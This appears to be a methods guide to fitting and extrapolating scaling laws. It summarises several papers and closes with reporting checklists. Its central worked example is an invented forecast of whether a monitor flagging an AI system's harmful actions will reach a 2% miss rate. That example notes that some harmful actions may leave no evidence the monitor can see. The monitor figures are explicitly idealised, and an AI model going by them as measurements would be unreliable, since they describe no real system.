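1. Choose the quantity, and write down the value at which the decision would change. A forecast of 1% to 5% is accurate enough for a 10% limit and useless for a 2% limit, so the threshold determines how much data to collect. Small models also have to register on the measure. *Hinted Scaling Laws* forecast scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest model in the fit. A standard fit came out 13 percentage points below the true score of 25.9%. When the small models got hints that lifted their scores above zero, the forecast came within 3 points.
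2. Hold the recipe fixed, vary one thing at a time, and repeat runs. If model size and data always grow together, a fit cannot separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) checked 24 published fits that used both variables, and 13 failed its test for this problem. Repeated runs show how much of the scatter comes from training itself.
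3. Fit the simplest curve and plot its residuals. As Zhao and Ren point out, a trend in the residuals can reveal a floor or a changing slope before anyone spends a large budget on the forecast.
4. Fit several forms, chosen before the data come in. At least one should level off and one should keep falling, because a forecast that depends on this choice needs to say so.
5. Leave out the largest scales, fit the rest and check the predictions, at more than one distance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted the pass rate of a 12-billion-parameter model from smaller and smaller models. The forecasts were useful only within about two orders of magnitude of compute.
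6. Report the spread of forecasts across every form and set of parameters that the data allow. A single best curve hides the uncertainty that matters most far from the data.
7. State the range of the data and the distance of the forecast in decades. Readers can then see whether the forecast goes further beyond the data than the data themselves extend.
8. Record the forecast, with its interval and the exact test, before anyone tests the large model. Otherwise a researcher who fitted several curves can present the one that turned out to be right.

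Studies disagree about how to tune models for the second step. Li and colleagues got less stable fits when they searched for the best learning rate at each scale, and they recommend fixing it or setting it by a formula. Lourie and colleagues forecast most accurately when they predicted only the loss at the best settings for each scale, and finding those settings requires a search. The two results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues suspect their search was too coarse, which would have left each model at a different distance from its own optimum. A team that cannot search thoroughly is probably better off with a formula.

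### A monitor with a 2% limit

An invented example shows how much the later steps can change a forecast. Suppose a developer wants a monitor to flag an AI system's harmful actions, and will rely on it only if its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it fails to flag, is at most 2%. The developer has trained monitors at six scales, each three times the last, and wants to forecast the miss rate at 729 times the largest of these scales.

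The table gives the miss rates, two fitted curves and the standard error from testing each monitor on 500 harmful actions. The rates are idealised, and real measurements would scatter around them by about the standard error.

| Scale | Miss rate | Straight log-log line | Curve with a 3% floor | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 19.3% | 19.9% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 15.2% | 15.3% | 15.2% | 1.6 |
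| 9 | 11.8% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 1.4 |
| 27 | 9.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 1.3 |
| 81 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 1.2 |
| 243 | 6.3% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 1.1 |
| 177,147 (forecast) | – | 1.5% | 3.5% | – |

The straight line has an exponent of 0.21 and an R² of 0.995. Its 95% prediction interval, calculated in the usual way from the residuals, runs from 1.2% to 1.9%. A developer who relied on this fit alone would report with 95% confidence that the monitor will meet the limit.

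The residuals suggest a floor, because both end points lie above the line and the four middle points lie below it. The second curve, 3% + 16.9%·x^(−0.30), fits the points more closely and never falls below 3%.

Another check uses the drops in miss rate from one scale to the next, which are 4.8, 3.4, 2.5, 1.7 and 1.3 points. A constant floor cancels out of each drop, so the drops follow a plain power law with or without one. The drops shrink by an average factor of 0.72 per step, and the miss rates by 0.79. For a power law without a floor, the two factors would be equal. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses differences of this kind to find starting values for its fits, because estimating a floor directly from a narrow range is unstable. Its estimators predicted held-out models in Pythia, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with an average error of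 5.9%.

With only 500 test cases per scale, though, neither check could detect a floor. The two curves differ by at most 0.7 points within the data, and the standard error is at least 1.1 points everywhere. The last drop, 1.3 points, has a standard error of 1.6.

Holding out the two largest scales doesn't settle the question either. A straight line fitted to the first four points predicts 7.1% and 5.5% for the last two, and a curve with a free floor predicts 7.5% and 6.2%. The actual values are 7.6% and 6.3%. The curve is much closer, but the line's misses of 0.5 and 0.8 points are also within one standard error.

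The interval of 1.2% to 1.9% was too narrow, even assuming the line is right, because it was calculated from the residuals, which were unusually small. Using the sampling errors instead gives 0.8% to 2.7%. A curve with a 5% floor also fits every measured rate to within one standard error, but it predicts 5.2%.

The developer could therefore report: "We measured the miss rate at six scales spanning 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecast it 2.9 orders of magnitude beyond the largest. Forecasts range from about 1% to 5%, depending mainly on whether the miss rate has a floor. We cannot tell from the data whether the monitor will meet the 2% limit." This is less satisfying than an R² of 0.995, but the developer can see from it that a safety plan should not be built around the monitor yet.

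### What would decide it

More test cases would eventually settle the question, but if the 3% floor is real, the developer would need about 20,000 harmful actions at each of the six scales for an 80% chance that the forecast's 95% interval excludes 2%. The largest scales should get the most test cases. In the straight-line forecast, the largest monitor has a weight of 1.4, so an error of one standard error, about 17% of its miss rate, shifts the forecast by roughly a quarter.

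A larger monitor would help much more. At 27 times the current largest scale, halfway to the target on a logarithmic axis, the line predicts a miss rate of 3.0% and the floor curve predicts 4.2%. Adding this scale cuts the number of test cases needed from about 20,000 per scale to just under 3,000. The developer has to weigh the cost of training one more monitor against the cost of collecting about 100,000 more harmful actions.

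*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) found a similar benefit from a longer range, in toy programs that accumulate mathematical rules. Over short runs, AIC selected a plain power law in 16% of 213 cases and a stretched exponential in 49%, with the rest divided between two other forms. In all five runs of at least 200 rounds, AIC selected a power law that levels off. The short runs ended before the curve flattened, so the levelling-off parameter could not be estimated from them.

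The easiest option may be to look for a reason to expect a floor. Some harmful actions may leave no evidence in anything the monitor reads, as with the privacy leaks that no monitor could distinguish from legitimate replies. At the largest scale, the monitor misses about 32 of 500 cases, and a person could read all the misses in an afternoon. If 15 of them contained no evidence, that would be 3% of the 500 cases, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 4.9%. The same share of 1,000 cases would give an interval from 2.0% to 4.3%, which would make the limit look out of reach at any scale. The developer would also learn that the monitor needs more information and that making it larger would not help.

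### Weighting the forms

A developer may have to decide before any of this evidence arrives. It could combine the curves by giving more weight to forms that did better on held-out scales, for example by making each weight inversely proportional to the mean squared error. In the monitor example, the floor curve would get about 99% of the weight because its errors were so much smaller.

That weight is far too extreme because its calculation ignores the noise in the two held-out measurements. A better method weights each curve by how probable those measurements would be under it, given their sampling errors. This gives the floor curve 59% and the line 41%. Allowing for uncertainty in the fitted parameters would bring the weights still closer together.

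The weighted average of the two forecasts is 2.7%, which neither curve predicts. Reporting both forecasts with their weights is more useful, because the decision depends on whether the result will be above or below 2%.

Past results could also inform the weights, but which form predicts best depends on the data, and no form has a good enough record to be used alone. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which proposed the broken form, compared five forms on held-out points. The broken form was best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while a power law with a floor was best on about 5% of each. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a simple power law predicted the results of larger models slightly better than the broken form did, and its accuracy depended less on where the researchers cut off the fit.

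Weights also cover only the forms that someone thought to include, and they reflect performance at the held-out distance. In the example, that distance is one decade, but the forecast goes nearly three decades beyond the data.

### Learning from invented curves

A Bayesian forecast starts with a prior, which says how plausible each possible curve is before any measurements. It then shifts the probability towards curves that match the data. Writing down a prior for every possible bend is difficult, so Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network on examples instead:

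1. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves with random noise. Some fell smoothly, some fell with one to three breaks, and some fell, rose and fell again.
2. They cut each curve at a random point and trained the network to predict the rest from the beginning. The network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of values, so its forecast includes its uncertainty.
3. They gave the trained network the beginning of a real curve. It produced a forecast in one pass, with no separate choice of form or number of breaks.

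The table compares the network's typical errors on real curves with those of three ordinary fits. The errors are differences of natural logarithms, so 0.03 is a miss of about 3%.

| Curves | Power law | Power law with a floor | Broken power law | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Language (44) | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Large language models (192) | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
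| Falling, rising, then falling (16) | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The network had the lowest average error in every group, though simpler fits did slightly better on some very regular curves. Its stated confidence was also more accurate than that of the other Bayesian methods in three of the four groups, but still not very accurate. By the paper's formula, its score on the language curves corresponds to a typical gap of about 34 percentage points between the stated confidence and how often the outcome fell inside the predicted range. Short curves may account for some of that gap, because a few points give only a rough estimate of that frequency.

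The assumptions built into the prior matter more for safety forecasts. Lee and colleagues adjusted the artificial curves by eye to resemble real ones, none of which measured a safety quantity. They also assumed that a curve falling at the last measurement has no further breaks, because they considered such breaks too hard to predict. The network therefore doesn't predict the kind of reversal that has made earlier forecasts wrong, and the one clear failure they show is a curve that fell throughout the data and then rose. The network also predicts that a rising curve will eventually fall, which is reasonable for training error but could be dangerously optimistic for a misbehaviour rate.

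For the monitor, such a network would give a range covering both curves. But with six noisy points, the probability it gave of meeting the limit would depend mostly on how many of the artificial curves had floors. Lee and colleagues advise combining the method with empirical checks.

A network of this type can also correct an ordinary fit. *Meta Models* fitted the standard five-parameter curve to 81 of Marin's Delphi runs, then used the network to predict the residuals. On seven larger runs, with up to 333 times the compute, the corrected curve's average error in loss was 0.009, compared with 0.149 for the curve alone, 0.053 for the network alone, and 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast. The corrected curve's error was about 0.005 at the two nearer budgets and 0.032 at the farthest, which had only one run.

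Forecasters can check intervals from any method against past outcomes. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 75% to 78%, which is good enough for most purposes. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculated 95% intervals for benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contained the true score. The width of these intervals came mostly from real differences between models, so a more precise fit would hardly have narrowed them. Neither check provides much evidence about forecasts that extrapolate several orders of magnitude further than the tests did.

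### What published fits leave out

Readers often cannot repeat these checks on a published fit. For their survey *(Mis)Fitting*, Li and colleagues recorded what 51 scaling papers reported.

| Information given | Papers |
|---|---|
| An equation for the trend | 45 |
| Training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Evaluation method | 29 |
| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
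| Measured scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Over half of the papers did not describe their fitting procedure or left out crucial details, such as the measure of mismatch or the search method. Most reported no meaningful validation of the fitted curve. Only a third provided the scores or checkpoints that an outsider would need to fit a different curve.

Li and colleagues also refitted three collections of training runs to see how much the missing details matter. In one test, they estimated the best ratio of training data to parameters, which many people put at about 20. The forecast for large budgets was below 18 when they used only runs with ratios of 18 or less, and above 22 when they used only runs with ratios of 22 or more, so the choice of runs largely determined the answer. Leaving out the largest models, changing the learning rate or starting the search from different values could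 also shift the result considerably, in no consistent direction.

Their checklist for authors has four parts:

- **The hypothesis:** the equation, its variables and parameters, where it comes from, and what it assumes about how the variables interact.
- **The training runs:** how many models, their sizes and data, how the authors counted parameters and compute, and how they chose settings such as the learning rate.
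- **The measurements:** which checkpoints the authors evaluated, on what test, and whether they smoothed or converted the scores.
- **The fit:** the measure of mismatch, the search method and its starting values, any excluded points, and how the authors tested the result.

The checklist would make most fits reproducible, which is its purpose. It does not include a decision threshold, forecasts from other functional forms, or a date showing that the forecast came before the result. In the monitor example, a paper could therefore complete every item and still report only the straight-line fit.

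### Reading a published fit

| Look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Number of scales, and the range in decades on both axes | The reader cannot judge how well the data determine the slope |
| Individual measurements or a residual plot | A high R² may hide a bend |
| Number of test items and repeated runs | The noise may be larger than the difference between rival curves |
| Every model tested, with reasons for exclusions | The trend may come from the choice of models |
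| A fixed recipe, or results for several model families | The slope may not apply to the next model |
| Forecasts from at least two forms | The interval assumes that the chosen form is right |
| A test on larger scales left out of the fit | The curve describes the data but has no record of predicting |
| Distance of the forecast in decades | The forecast may go much further than any test of the method |
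| A forecast dated before the result | The authors may have chosen the curve after seeing the answer |
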